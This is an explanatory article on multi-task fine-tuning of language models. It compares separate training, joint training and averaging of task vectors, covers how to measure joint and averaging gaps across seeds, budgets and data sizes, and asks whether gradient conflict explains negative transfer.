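# Task conflicts in multi-task fine-tuning, and what they imply for averaging models

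## Three ways to fine-tune one model for several tasks

Fine-tuning is further training meant to make a neural network with general abilities good at a particular job. A language model computes its output from billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers first set these numbers by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict pieces of text across a very large general collection. Anyone who needs a model for a narrower job, such as sorting customer emails, can then continue training the pretrained model on examples of that job.

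Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same training procedure. A loss function turns the model's errors on a batch of examples into a single number, where lower is better. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient at the new weights, and repeats this many thousands of times.

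Suppose a company needs a model for maths problems, writing code and chatting with customers, which is a fairly ordinary request. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned models for maths, code and instruction following, among other domains, to combine them. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compared a company's options on customer-support work at Dialpad, a business communications firm. The company can fine-tune a separate model for each task, fine-tune one model on all the tasks together, or fine-tune separate models and then average them.

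### Training apart, training together, averaging

In separate training, the company makes three copies of the pretrained model and fine-tunes each on one task, producing a maths specialist, a code specialist and a chat specialist. The pretrained weights are θ₀, and the specialists' weights are θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ respectively. The code data cannot damage the maths specialist, because training one copy does not change the weights of another.

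In joint training the company fine-tunes a single model on all the data mixed together, so every task shares the same parameters. The training minimises a weighted sum of the task losses:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + w₃L₃(θ)

Here L₁ is the loss on maths examples, L₂ on code and L₃ on chat, and the weights w are positive and add up to one. Teams often don't choose the w's explicitly. For example, drawing half of the training examples from the code data in effect sets w₂ to a half.

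The gradient of this sum is the same weighted sum of the three task gradients, so each training step is a compromise between the tasks. Two task gradients can conflict, meaning that their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is negative. When the maths and code gradients conflict, a small step down the maths gradient lowers the maths loss but raises the code loss. Gradient conflict describes one moment in training, and later steps may reverse its effect.

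Task conflict means that tasks need different values of the same shared parameters. Negative transfer means that a task scores lower after training with other tasks than after separate training under a matched budget. Task conflict is a proposed explanation for this measured outcome, which can also have other causes, such as too few steps on one of the tasks.

Averaging starts from the specialists. Subtract the pretrained weights from the maths specialist's weights and you get the maths task vector, τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀, a record of how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved every weight. The term comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which also showed that adding several task vectors to a pretrained model can give one model that handles all of the tasks. The averaged model uses their mean:

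averaged model = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃)/3

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, write the merged model in this form for any number of tasks. Substituting the definition of τ shows that the merged model equals (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/3, the mean of the specialists' weights. For example, a weight might be 0.50 after pretraining, 0.56 in the maths specialist, 0.47 in the code specialist and 0.50 in the chat specialist. The mean change is 0.01, so the weight is 0.51 in the averaged model. The maths change has shrunk to a sixth of its size, partly because the code change was in the opposite direction and partly because the sum of the changes is divided by three. The division would shrink each change even if the tasks changed different weights.

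Merging means building one model from several specialists by combining their task vectors, with little or no further training. The simplest way to merge is to average the task vectors.

Averaging the weights of two networks generally doesn't give a usable model if they were trained from different random starting points. It can work for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model because, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, and a given unit inside the network keeps roughly the role it had after pretraining. They also show that if C limits how sharply the loss curves, the loss at the midpoint of two models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most C/8 times the squared distance between the models' weights.

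That bound is weaker than it seems when the two models do different tasks. On maths problems, "the mean of their two losses" includes the loss of the code specialist, which may be poor at maths. Even if the two specialists are close together and satisfy the bound comfortably, their average can be much worse at maths than the maths specialist.

### Adapters and federated rounds

Many teams fine-tune without changing the original weights. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced the usual method, which freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a small update to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. The model then computes with W + BA. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers,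 1/256 as many as W. The pair is called a LoRA adapter, and a specialist is the shared pretrained model plus one adapter.

The task vector for that matrix is BA, so the averaging formula still applies, as long as one averages the three products. Averaging the three B's and the three A's separately and then multiplying the results generally gives a different matrix.

Sometimes the data cannot sit in one place. Federated learning is training in which clients (phones, hospitals, separate firms) keep their data and send only model updates to a server, which combines them over one or more rounds. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it at Google for phones, whose data is often private, bulky or both. The basic method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, and one round of it goes like this:

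1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a while.
3. The clients send their new weights back.
4. The server takes the weighted mean of those weights, with each client counting in proportion to its number of examples, and the result becomes the model for the next round.

The server's combining step is called aggregation. A client with 6,000 of the 10,000 examples in total gets a weight of 0.6.

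Federated averaging also shows how the company's options relate. Suppose three clients start from the pretrained model, one holding maths data, one code and one chat, in equal amounts. If each client trains to completion and the server averages once, the result is the averaged model above. If each client instead takes one gradient step before the server averages, the result is one step of joint training that weights the tasks equally, because the mean of the three steps is a step along the mean gradient. This equality is exact for plain gradient descent, but common optimisers that keep running statistics on each client break it slightly. Joint training and averaging are therefore two extremes of how long the tasks train separately before their weights are combined. Joint training computes every gradient at weights that all tasks share, whereas each specialist computes its gradients at its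 own weights, which drift further from the others' as training goes on, and nothing corrects this drift during training.

### Why one model

The obvious way to handle three tasks is to fine-tune a separate specialist for each. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes about 16 gigabytes, so three full copies take 48, and each needs its own serving endpoint. *LoRA* called deploying separate copies prohibitively expensive for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Adapters avoid most of the extra storage, since three of them can share one frozen model, but each request still has to be routed to the right specialist.

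Routing a request to a model fine-tuned for the wrong task can give much worse results than using the untuned model. Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on chatbot responses alone. It scored 42.3 on that task, on a 100-point measure of word overlap with reference answers, but 18.1 on question answering and 14.4 on dialogue summaries. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 49.0 on question answering and 38.2 on dialogue summaries.

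Privacy can also be a reason to average models. If the maths, code and chat data belong to parties who may not share them, ordinary joint training is impossible, and some form of averaging is the remaining option. For federated learning, Tsouvalas, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2025) argue in *Many-Task Federated Fine-Tuning via Unified Task Vectors* that using a single model saves resources and may improve results on tasks with little data of their own. Earlier methods required the server to keep a separate model for each client or group of similar tasks.

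### Why people expected joint training to help

For a long time, the main argument for joint training was that learning one task can help a model learn others, not that it saves storage. In the classic account, *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks with one output per task on top of a single shared hidden layer (the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output). The error gradients from all the tasks add up at that layer, so each task shapes the representation the others use.

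In one experiment, Caruana trained a single network to choose a steering direction from simulated road images and to do eight side tasks, such as locating the road's centre and edges. Its steering error was 0.058, about 16 percent lower than the 0.069 of the best single-task network trained on the same images. The comparison favoured the single-task networks, since Caruana tried four sizes for them and did not tune the joint network's size.

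Caruana proposed several mechanisms. If two tasks depend on the same hidden feature and their labels carry independent noise, a network trained on both can average over the noise and estimate the feature better, as if it had more data. If a feature is easy to learn from one task but hard to learn from another, the network can learn it from the first and use it for the second, which Caruana called "eavesdropping". To check that the information in the side tasks was responsible for the advantage, he randomly shuffled their labels among the training examples. The advantage largely vanished, which rules out the explanation that any extra output would help as much.

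Caruana acknowledged that joint training sometimes hurt performance, and he advised testing it on each new problem. He also wrote that the point of training tasks together was "not to reduce the number of models that must be learned", and where the tasks competed he usually preferred to optimise them one at a time. The company's motive is nearly the opposite. His networks also started from random weights, whereas a pretrained language model already has a rich shared representation before fine-tuning, so a side task presumably has less to contribute. His tasks mostly shared the same inputs, while the company's have inputs as different as coding problems and customer complaints.

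The optimism returned at a much larger scale with instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as plain-language instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on a mix of 62 datasets, always holding out the type of task to be tested. Held-out scores generally rose as more types of task were added, but at 8 billion parameters and below, instruction tuning made them worse. *ZeroPrompt* (2022) increased the mix to 1,000 tasks and reported that a 0.4-billion-parameter model could match one of 12 billion on unseen tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) assembled 1,616 tasks and also found steady gains from adding tasks, though larger models stayed clearly better in its experiments. Its 11-billion-parameter model scored 62.0 on unseen English tasks,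 against 52.1 for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

These results are good evidence about tasks absent from the training data, with an untuned or differently tuned model as the baseline. The company, however, has data for all three of its tasks and wants to know whether a joint model matches the specialists on them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on the evaluation tasks, and it reached 74.3, but they trained it on all 119 tasks at once. The comparison shows the value of having a task's own data but doesn't test joint against separate training.

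Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) came closer to the company's question in *ExT5*. They found that mixing 107 labelled tasks into pretraining raised a standard benchmark score from 76.1 to 79.9. But they also fine-tuned an already pretrained model jointly on pairs of task families, such as summarisation and dialogue. In 21 of 56 cases, the model did worse on a family than when it was fine-tuned only on the same amount of that family's data. When the comparison held total computation equal instead, it did worse in 38 of 56 cases.

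Adding tasks can therefore help on average even when training with a particular task does harm. Siboni and Rostami (2026) make this point formally in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*. A score that rises with the number of tasks shows only that the average added task helps, so it doesn't justify adding every available task.

### The two questions

Laskar and colleagues tested almost the same choice the company faces, using thirteen models and two suites of four tasks each. For most models, joint training scored close to the specialists. On the suite of public datasets, the specialists led by 1.2 points on average and never by more than 2.8. On Dialpad's own data, joint training did much worse in one case, Qwen3-1.7B, where the joint model averaged 58.0 and the specialists 64.5. Most of that gap came from labelling the outcome of a call, where the score fell from 76.2 to 54.6, while the joint model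 was slightly better at meeting summaries and call-purpose labels. They also merged several public-suite specialists, using a method that resolves disagreements in sign between task vectors. The merged models scored below joint training, and going from three specialists to four did not raise the average score.

A task's joint gap is its joint-training score minus its separate-training score. The call-outcome task above has a joint gap of −21.6. Under a matched budget, a negative joint gap is negative transfer. A task's averaging gap is its score in the averaged model minus its joint-training score. The sum of the two gaps is the averaged model's score on the task minus the specialist's.

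If joint training does worse than separate training, the company can't conclude that averaging the specialists will fail too. The joint run may have done worse because of its own task weights or budget, and the specialists weren't trained in that run. Good results from joint training don't guarantee that averaging will work either. In the Dialpad study, joint training mostly worked, but merging still fell short.

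## Measuring whether joint training loses to separate training

A joint gap is the difference between two scores, so the company has to train both kinds of model to compute one. For its maths, code and chat tasks, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune three specialists, each from its own copy of the same pretrained model.
2. Fine-tune one joint model on the three datasets mixed together.
3. Score each specialist on its own task's test set and the joint model on all three test sets, with the same prompts and metrics.
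4. Repeat everything with new random seeds, average the scores over the seeds, and subtract task by task.

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. Runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and somewhat different scores. Suppose the chat scores of both the specialist and the joint model vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run of each, the standard error of the joint gap is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so a gap of −3 could easily be due to chance. With three runs of each, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points.

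### Relative changes and their mean

Differences in points are hard to compare across tasks. Four points is a lot where the specialist scores 20 and not much where it scores 90, and on some metrics, such as error rates, lower is better. The usual remedy is to divide the difference by the specialist's score. If Sᵢ is the specialist's score on task i and Jᵢ is the joint model's, then:

relative change on task i = (−1)^lᵢ × (Jᵢ − Sᵢ) / Sᵢ

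The exponent lᵢ is 1 if lower is better on that metric and 0 otherwise, so a positive value always means that joint training helped. With T tasks, the mean relative change is:

Δ = (1/T) × (the sum of the T relative changes)

*Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey of vision models, defines the measure this way. *TabPFN-MT* (2026) applies it to a model for tabular data and credits it to Maninis and colleagues (2019).

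In an invented example, the specialists score 80 on maths, 60 on code and 50 on chat, and the joint model scores 84, 61 and 43. The relative changes are +5%, +1.7% and −14%, with a mean of −2.4%. Two tasks improved and chat lost about a seventh of its score, but someone who saw only the mean might think that every task got slightly worse. Adding a fourth task that gained 15% would raise the mean to +1.9% without improving chat.

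On real benchmarks too, joint training can raise the average score while lowering the scores on some tasks. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, fine-tuned T5, a language model that handles every task as turning one text into another, on nine of the ten tasks in the DecaNLP benchmark. Averaged over three seeds, the mean score rose from 56.1 with separate training to 60.5 with joint training. But the translation score fell from 23.7 to 22.4, and the score for writing database queries fell from 60.3 to 58.1.

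More than half of the rise in the mean came from one pronoun-resolution task, which went from 27.4 to 47.6. Relative changes exaggerate this task's effect because they divide by the specialist's score, which is small where the specialist is weak. The mean relative change over the nine tasks is about +12%, or about +4% without the pronoun task. The mean is a reasonable summary, but the company should read it alongside the per-task changes and decide in advance how large a loss on any one task it would accept.

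### Adding the averaged model

The company also wants to know about the average of its specialists. Once it has trained them, it can build the averaged model with no further training and score it on the same test sets. If Aᵢ is the averaged model's score on task i, then:

Aᵢ − Sᵢ = (Jᵢ − Sᵢ) + (Aᵢ − Jᵢ)

The total gap is on the left, and the joint gap and the averaging gap are on the right. In the invented example, the averaged model scores 72, 50 and 40.

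| | Maths | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Joint model | 84 | 61 | 43 |
| Averaged model | 72 | 50 | 40 |
| Joint gap | +4 | +1 | −7 |
| Averaging gap | −12 | −11 | −3 |
| Total gap | −8 | −10 | −10 |

Code and chat both lose 10 points in total, but the company should treat them differently. The joint model is slightly better at code than the specialist, so a single set of weights can hold that skill, and the loss comes from averaging. On chat, the joint model already loses 7 of the 10 points, and averaging loses the other 3. A merging method that only matched joint training would recover 3 points on chat and 11 on code.

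The split is only an accounting device, since the specialists' weights are averaged directly, without going through the joint model. The joint score is also not a strict upper limit on the merged model's score, because a better joint run might exist and a merged model can in principle beat a poor joint one.

The additive identity also holds for relative changes, as long as both gaps are divided by the specialist's score. *Multi-task Code LLMs* (Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues, 2026) reports results in this form for two tasks, writing code and summarising it, with four metrics each. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, joint training scored 1.3% below the specialists on average, and the plain average of the two specialists scored 7.2% below, so the averaging gap was −5.9%. At 7 billion parameters, the joint gap was −2.6% and the averaging gap was −1.9%. The joint gap grew with model size while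 the averaging gap shrank, so in this study the joint gap would have been a poor guide to the averaging gap.

*HR-Merge* (2026) reports scores on eight image-classification tasks of 90.5 for the specialists, 88.9 for a joint model and 85.2 for a merged one. The joint model is therefore 1.6 points below the specialists, and the merged model is a further 3.7 points below the joint model. These numbers are only indicative, because the joint figure comes from a different paper and the merging method is more elaborate than averaging.

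Seeds matter more for an averaged model because each specialist's seed affects the result. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, merged four specialists built on Laya, a small model for multiple-choice decisions. They measured retention, the share of each specialist's gain that survives merging. Swapping one specialist for a copy trained with another seed moved the average retention by up to 8 percentage points, while their two joint runs differed by 4 points.

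Noise can also create a false relationship between the joint gap and the averaging gap, because the joint score is added in the first and subtracted in the second. If an unlucky seed lowers the joint model's chat score by 2 points, the joint gap looks 2 points worse and the averaging gap 2 points better. Over many tasks, this makes the tasks that lose most under joint training seem to lose least from averaging, even if the two losses are unrelated. Noise also makes the joint gap and the total gap seem to rise and fall together, because both subtract the same specialist's score. A test of whether a joint loss predicts an averaging loss should compute the two gaps from separate training runs.

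### Choices that change the verdict

**Budget.** Suppose the company has 10,000 training examples for each task. If it matches examples per task, the joint model sees 10,000 chat examples, as many as the chat specialist, plus 20,000 others. If it matches the total budget of each run, the joint model sees 10,000 examples, of which about 3,300 are chat. If that model does worse at chat than the specialist, the reason may only be that it trained on a third as many chat examples.

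The choice of what to match can change the result: in the *ExT5* experiments with pairs of task families, joint training lost nearly twice as often under matched computation as under matched data per family. Matching examples per task is the better test for task conflict. It also keeps the comparison fair on computation, since three specialists together process the same 30,000 examples as the joint model. Matching total examples per model makes sense if the company can do only one short run. Some experiments on choosing tasks leave the target task's own data out of the mix, so they measure whether the other tasks can substitute for that data and don't give a joint gap.

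**Tuning effort.** The best training settings for a specialist, such as the learning rate, may be poor ones for the joint model. A team that tries twenty settings for its joint method and one for the specialists will usually find that joint training wins. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* runs a grid search for every model, including the single-task baselines, and trains those baselines until they converge. This takes a lot of compute, so small studies often use one set of values for every model.

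Models can get worse if training goes on too long, so teams save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and keep the best. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands that involve several simulated apps. One specialist learned the easy errands, another the medium ones, and a joint model learned both. The specialists peaked at the fifth of about ten rounds and the joint model at the ninth. After its peak, one specialist's average reward fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Comparing the final checkpoints would therefore have made the joint model look better against that specialist than it was.

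The company should choose checkpoints on validation data kept separate from the training and test data. Even then, the comparison slightly favors the specialists, because each can stop at its own best checkpoint while the joint model has one stopping point for all the tasks. This is a real disadvantage of having one model. To measure it, the company can also score the joint model on each task at its best checkpoint for that task.

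McClendon tested on 168 errands. The joint model completed 16.1% of them, the specialists 12.5% and 13.7%, and two merged models 14.3% and 15.5%. Only the errands where two models disagree help show which is better. The joint model completed 14 errands that the better merged model missed, and the merged model completed 13 that the joint model missed. With that much disagreement, the gap would have to reach about 6 percentage points to rule out chance. So the result is compatible with merging being as good as joint training or several points worse.

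AppWorld checks each errand with several automatic tests, and the result reversed on the same errands when models were scored by the average share of tests they passed. The joint model scored 0.54 and the merged models 0.45 and 0.46, a difference too large to be chance in the choice of errands. But the medium-errand specialist also beat both merged models on this finer metric, though it had completed fewer errands than either. McClendon, who trained each model only once, treats the reversal as a warning about metrics and draws no conclusion about merging.

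The customer-support study has the same problem on a smaller scale. Laskar and colleagues tested call-purpose labels on 200 calls, so the joint Qwen3-1.7B model's half-point advantage on that task is a difference of one call. The 21.6-point loss on call outcomes, measured on 315 test calls, is far too large to be this kind of noise.

A joint gap near zero can also mean that the specialist and the joint model are equally bad, so the company should always score the pretrained model as a second baseline, which requires no training. Laskar and colleagues had only 200 training examples for question answering, and these came from simulated conversations, while experts wrote the test answers. The pretrained Qwen3-8B scored 49.0 on this task, its specialist 39.6 and the joint model 39.8. The joint gap is only +0.2, but fine-tuning lowered the score by about nine points either way. For six of the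 seven models with full results, the pretrained version beat every fine-tuned version on this task. The metric counts overlapping words, so part of the drop may come from differences in style.

### Four code-analysis tasks in one adapter

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Skills*, ran the comparison with adapters on four small code models: UniXcoder, CodeT5+, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, from about 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The four tasks were:

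- clone detection, deciding whether two Java methods do the same thing, with about 90,000 training pairs
- vulnerability detection, deciding whether a C function has a security hole, with about 22,000 training functions
- flaky-test prediction, deciding whether a software test passes or fails unpredictably, with about 13,000 training tests
- code search, finding the right piece of code for a description in English, with about 252,000 training queries

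The experiments compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and three other ways of adding a small module to a frozen model. Serial adapters are small networks inserted in each layer, parallel adapters run alongside each layer, and prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to the model's attention. Each joint run drew equal numbers of examples from the four tasks at every step, repeating the smaller datasets as needed, and learned the task weights during training.

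One shared module replaces four, and joint training also processes less text. For Qwen, the joint runs reached their best validation score after processing 45 to 86% less text than the four specialist runs combined, depending on the type of module. For DeepSeek, the reduction was 13 to 69%.

Averaged over the four tasks, joint training scored 1 to 3 points lower than separate training, a loss Akli and colleagues consider acceptable. The effect varied widely by task. Averaged over the models, clone detection lost 1.3 to 1.5 points and flaky-test prediction gained 0.2 to 4.2. Vulnerability detection lost 2.3 to 3.6 points with three of the modules and gained 1.7 with prefix tuning. Code search lost 7 to 11 points with every type of module.

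The code-search score is the reciprocal of the rank at which the right answer appears, averaged over queries and multiplied by 100. With serial adapters, the average over the four models fell from 38.8 to 27.9. Because scores on this scale are low, that 10.9-point drop is a 28% loss. This rules out the joint model for a company whose customers search code, regardless of its mean score over all tasks.

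The loss on code search also varies with the model. With LoRA it was 2.5 points for UniXcoder and 15.5 for CodeT5+. For DeepSeek-Coder, even the sign depends on how one fine-tunes:

| DeepSeek-Coder on code search | Specialist | Joint model | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 27.9 | 30.7 | +2.8 |
| Parallel adapter | 36.6 | 33.2 | −3.4 |
| Serial adapter | 41.8 | 30.8 | −10.9 |
| LoRA | 43.6 | 33.9 | −9.7 |

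The sensible comparison is between the best specialist and the best joint model, and there joint training loses by 9.7 points. Joint training looks helpful under full fine-tuning because the specialist is a weak baseline. It scores 27.9, while another method gets 43.6 from the same model and data. The joint scores are all within about three points of each other. Akli and colleagues used one fixed rate for full fine-tuning and another for the small modules, and they suggest that DeepSeek-Coder may have needed its own learning rate.

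It is harder to tell whether task conflict caused that loss. The joint runs used less computation because they stopped early, and code search has by far the most training data, so it may have needed longer training. For both Qwen and DeepSeek, the parallel adapter saved the least computation and also lost the least on code search. This is what one would expect if undertraining caused part of the loss, though the evidence is only six runs, all with a single seed. Running the joint models for longer would settle the question.

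### How much data there is

All these comparisons use one amount of training data, and the verdict can change with the amount. A learning curve plots a model's test score against the number of training examples n. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, fit each curve with the formula:

score = c − exp(b − a·n)

The ceiling c is the score the model approaches with unlimited data, a is how fast it gets there, and b sets how far below the ceiling it starts. Joint training can change each of these separately. Lowering b is equivalent to giving the task a head start of some number of examples, but if joint training lowers c, more data cannot make up the loss.

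An invented example shows how the two effects can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that with n tenths of the full dataset, the specialist scores 80 − 40·e^(−0.5n) and the joint model scores 76 − 20·e^(−0.5n). The joint model leads 63.9 to 55.7 with one tenth of the data, but the specialist leads 79.6 to 75.8 with nine tenths. The curves cross a little after three tenths. The joint model starts half as far from its ceiling as the specialist does from its own, which is equivalent to having about 1.4 tenths more data. Once the task has plenty of its own examples, this advantage no longer makes up for the joint model's lower ceiling.

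Millinghoffer and colleagues fitted such curves to 244 tasks, each predicting whether a chemical compound acts on a particular protein. They split about 50,000 compounds into ten parts, trained on one to nine of them, and compared a separate network for each task with one network for all the tasks. Joint training significantly improved 137 tasks on one standard ranking measure and 94 on another, without correction for the number of tests. The tasks that gained most tended to be those whose ceiling rose (rank correlation 0.51). The speed a was unrelated to the gain.

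They also extended the formula to count the examples of all other tasks, n′, alongside the task's own:

score = c − exp(b − a·n − a′·n′)

The ratio a′/a is the number of the task's own examples that one example from elsewhere is worth. This separates two reasons why a joint model might do well, a useful supply of related data and a higher limit on performance, which are mixed together in a single joint gap. The networks in this study were small and started from random weights, and the paper reports no task whose two curves cross. It therefore gives stronger support for measuring at several data sizes than for any claim about how pretrained language models behave.

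*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence of a crossing in language models, on the company's own three tasks. The paper compares LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters fine-tuned on maths, code and chat data, separately and mixed. The comparison uses all of the data and 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 of it, with the same number of examples per task in the separate and mixed runs. With 1/256 of the data, mixing generally helped, and it helped the larger models more on maths and chat. The exception was code with the 7-billion-parameter model, where the scores were too low to show much. With all of the data, mixing hurt that model on all three tasks. Its score curves for separate and mixed training crossed between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data, and 1/64 of the chat data is only about 1,500 examples.

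*Charting Empirical Laws for LLM Fine-Tuning in Scientific Multi-Discipline Learning* (2026) also varied the amount of data used to fine-tune models on one scientific discipline or on several. Training on several gave lower accuracy on average, and the scores were less stable as the data grew. If scores vary that unevenly, a comparison at a single data size can make joint training look better or worse than it is.

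The company can check this by repeating the whole comparison on half and a quarter of its existing examples. If the chat joint gap is +3 with a quarter of the data, 0 with half and −4 with all of it, collecting more chat data will probably increase the joint model's disadvantage. If the gap is −4 at all three sizes, the amount of data is unlikely to be the reason for the loss.

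## Finding out why joint training loses

If the chat joint gap stays at −4 points regardless of the amount of data, the company has to look for another cause. Researchers have mostly proposed four causes. The tasks' gradients may conflict. One task may dominate the updates because its gradients are larger or its dataset is bigger. The shared parameters may be too few to hold all the skills. Or the joint model may fit its chat training data as well as the specialist does but answer new chats worse.

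The company can narrow the list of causes with little compute by measuring the loss on only the chat training examples, at each saved checkpoint of the specialist and the joint model. The joint run's total loss doesn't help because it mixes three tasks. If the joint model's chat loss is still falling when training stops, the run was too short, which may be what happened to code search in the adapter experiments of Akli and colleagues. If it has levelled off above the specialist's, the joint model has trouble fitting the chat data, which conflict, imbalance or lack of capacity could explain. If both models reach the same training loss but the joint model scores lower on the test set, it generalises less well to examples outside the training data.

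### Gradient conflict

Gradient cosine similarity measures how far two tasks' gradients agree in direction. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The value is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. A negative value is called gradient conflict.

In a model with only two weights, suppose the maths gradient is g₁ = (2, 0) and the chat gradient is g₂ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −2. Their lengths are 2 and √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is −2 / (2√2), or about −0.71, and the angle is 135 degrees.

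For a small step, the change in a task's loss is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step down the maths gradient alone moves the weights by (−0.2, 0), which lowers the maths loss by about 0.4 and raises the chat loss by about 0.2. Joint training steps down the mean gradient, (0.5, 0.5), and moves the weights by (−0.05, −0.05), which lowers the maths loss by about 0.1 and leaves the chat loss roughly unchanged. If the gradients conflict like this throughout training, the chat loss can stall even though the chat gradient is far from zero.

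This is the popular explanation of negative transfer, and *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) still presents it as a central challenge of the field. Its arithmetic is sound, but the experiments that tested it between 2022 and 2024 mostly found that it does not account for lower test scores.

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used DomainNet, which has about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick doodles. They treated each style as a task and fine-tuned ResNet-18, a small pretrained image network, on one style for 25,000 steps. From that point they repeatedly drew a batch from the target style and a batch from the others, recorded the cosine between the two gradients and took one joint step. They compared the target's validation accuracy after this step with its accuracy after a step on the target alone. The cosine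 was only weakly related to the change in accuracy, and the joint step sometimes did more harm when the gradients agreed closely.

They then replaced the other styles with a penalty on large weights, a standard way to reduce overfitting. A step can still improve validation accuracy when the penalty's gradient conflicts with the target's. Another task could help in the same way, by slowing the fit to the training data while improving results on new data.

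The design measures single steps on a model that has already finished learning the target, so it would miss a conflict that matters early or builds up slowly. Its gradients also came from small batches, which add noise to the true gradient. The noise makes both tasks' gradients longer without, on average, changing their inner product, so it pulls the cosine toward zero. If the noise is three times as long as the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.7 shows up as about −0.07. The nearly orthogonal gradients that Jiang and colleagues found in most draws are therefore weak evidence that the tasks were unrelated. It is better to average each task's gradient over many batches before taking the cosine, and to compare the result with the cosine between two such averages for the same task.

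One full-length result from the same paper is stronger evidence. The doodle style scored 73.0 with separate training and 50.8 with equally weighted joint training, a drop of about 22 points. Gradient projection, which removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient, recovered none of that drop and left the score at 50.4.

In their T5 experiments, Mueller and colleagues compared joint models that had a separate output module for each task with joint models that shared every parameter. The average cosine between task gradients followed a similar course in both, and mostly the same tasks gained or lost, which fits the popular explanation. But differences in gradient length between the tasks did not predict transfer. In another test, they removed the short text that marks which task an input belongs to. Late in training the gradients then conflicted slightly less, yet the score for judging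 sentence similarity was 48.2 instead of 67.9, and the score for judging whether one sentence follows from another was 51.0 instead of 68.5. Presumably the model often could not tell which task to do, and the cosine did not reflect this.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, varied the amount of conflict between tasks. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, into 20 five-way tasks, such as telling kinds of fish apart. They trained three target tasks with randomly chosen partners, in groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks, and measured the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the joint gradient. Lower similarity went with worse optimisation, including a target loss that rose more sharply when they nudged the weights. But similarity had almost no correlation with the target's test accuracy, and the fish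 task did best with the partners that gave the lowest similarity.

Their measure falls as tasks are added, even if none of them conflict. If two tasks have orthogonal gradients of equal length, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the sum, and with twenty such tasks the cosine is 0.22. Low similarity in this experiment may therefore partly reflect training on more images, which could help the target. The result still counts against using the cosine as a predictor, but it doesn't show that conflict is harmless.

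Work from 2026 gives further reasons to distrust a single cosine:

- **A high cosine can hide disagreement.** *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) trained on several wordings of the same task. The cosines were always positive and fairly high, yet many individual entries of the gradients had opposite signs. The gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), for instance, have a cosine of 0.8 although they disagree about the second weight.
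- **Supervised fine-tuning may rarely produce negative cosines.** *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) assumes that the gradients of all tasks share a dominant direction and derives that their cosines then stay above a positive minimum, which does not carry over to reinforcement learning. It measures interference by the inner product, which also depends on the gradients' lengths.
- **The cosine also reflects the data.** *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) studied predictions about molecules. On a dataset of drug side effects in which every task covers the same compounds, the cosines correlated at 0.94 with empirically measured relations between the tasks. The match got steadily worse as the experimenters gave the tasks fewer compounds in common.

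The last point matters for the company because its maths, code and chat datasets share no examples. A low cosine between maths and chat might be due as much to the difference between equations and conversation as to the tasks needing different weights.

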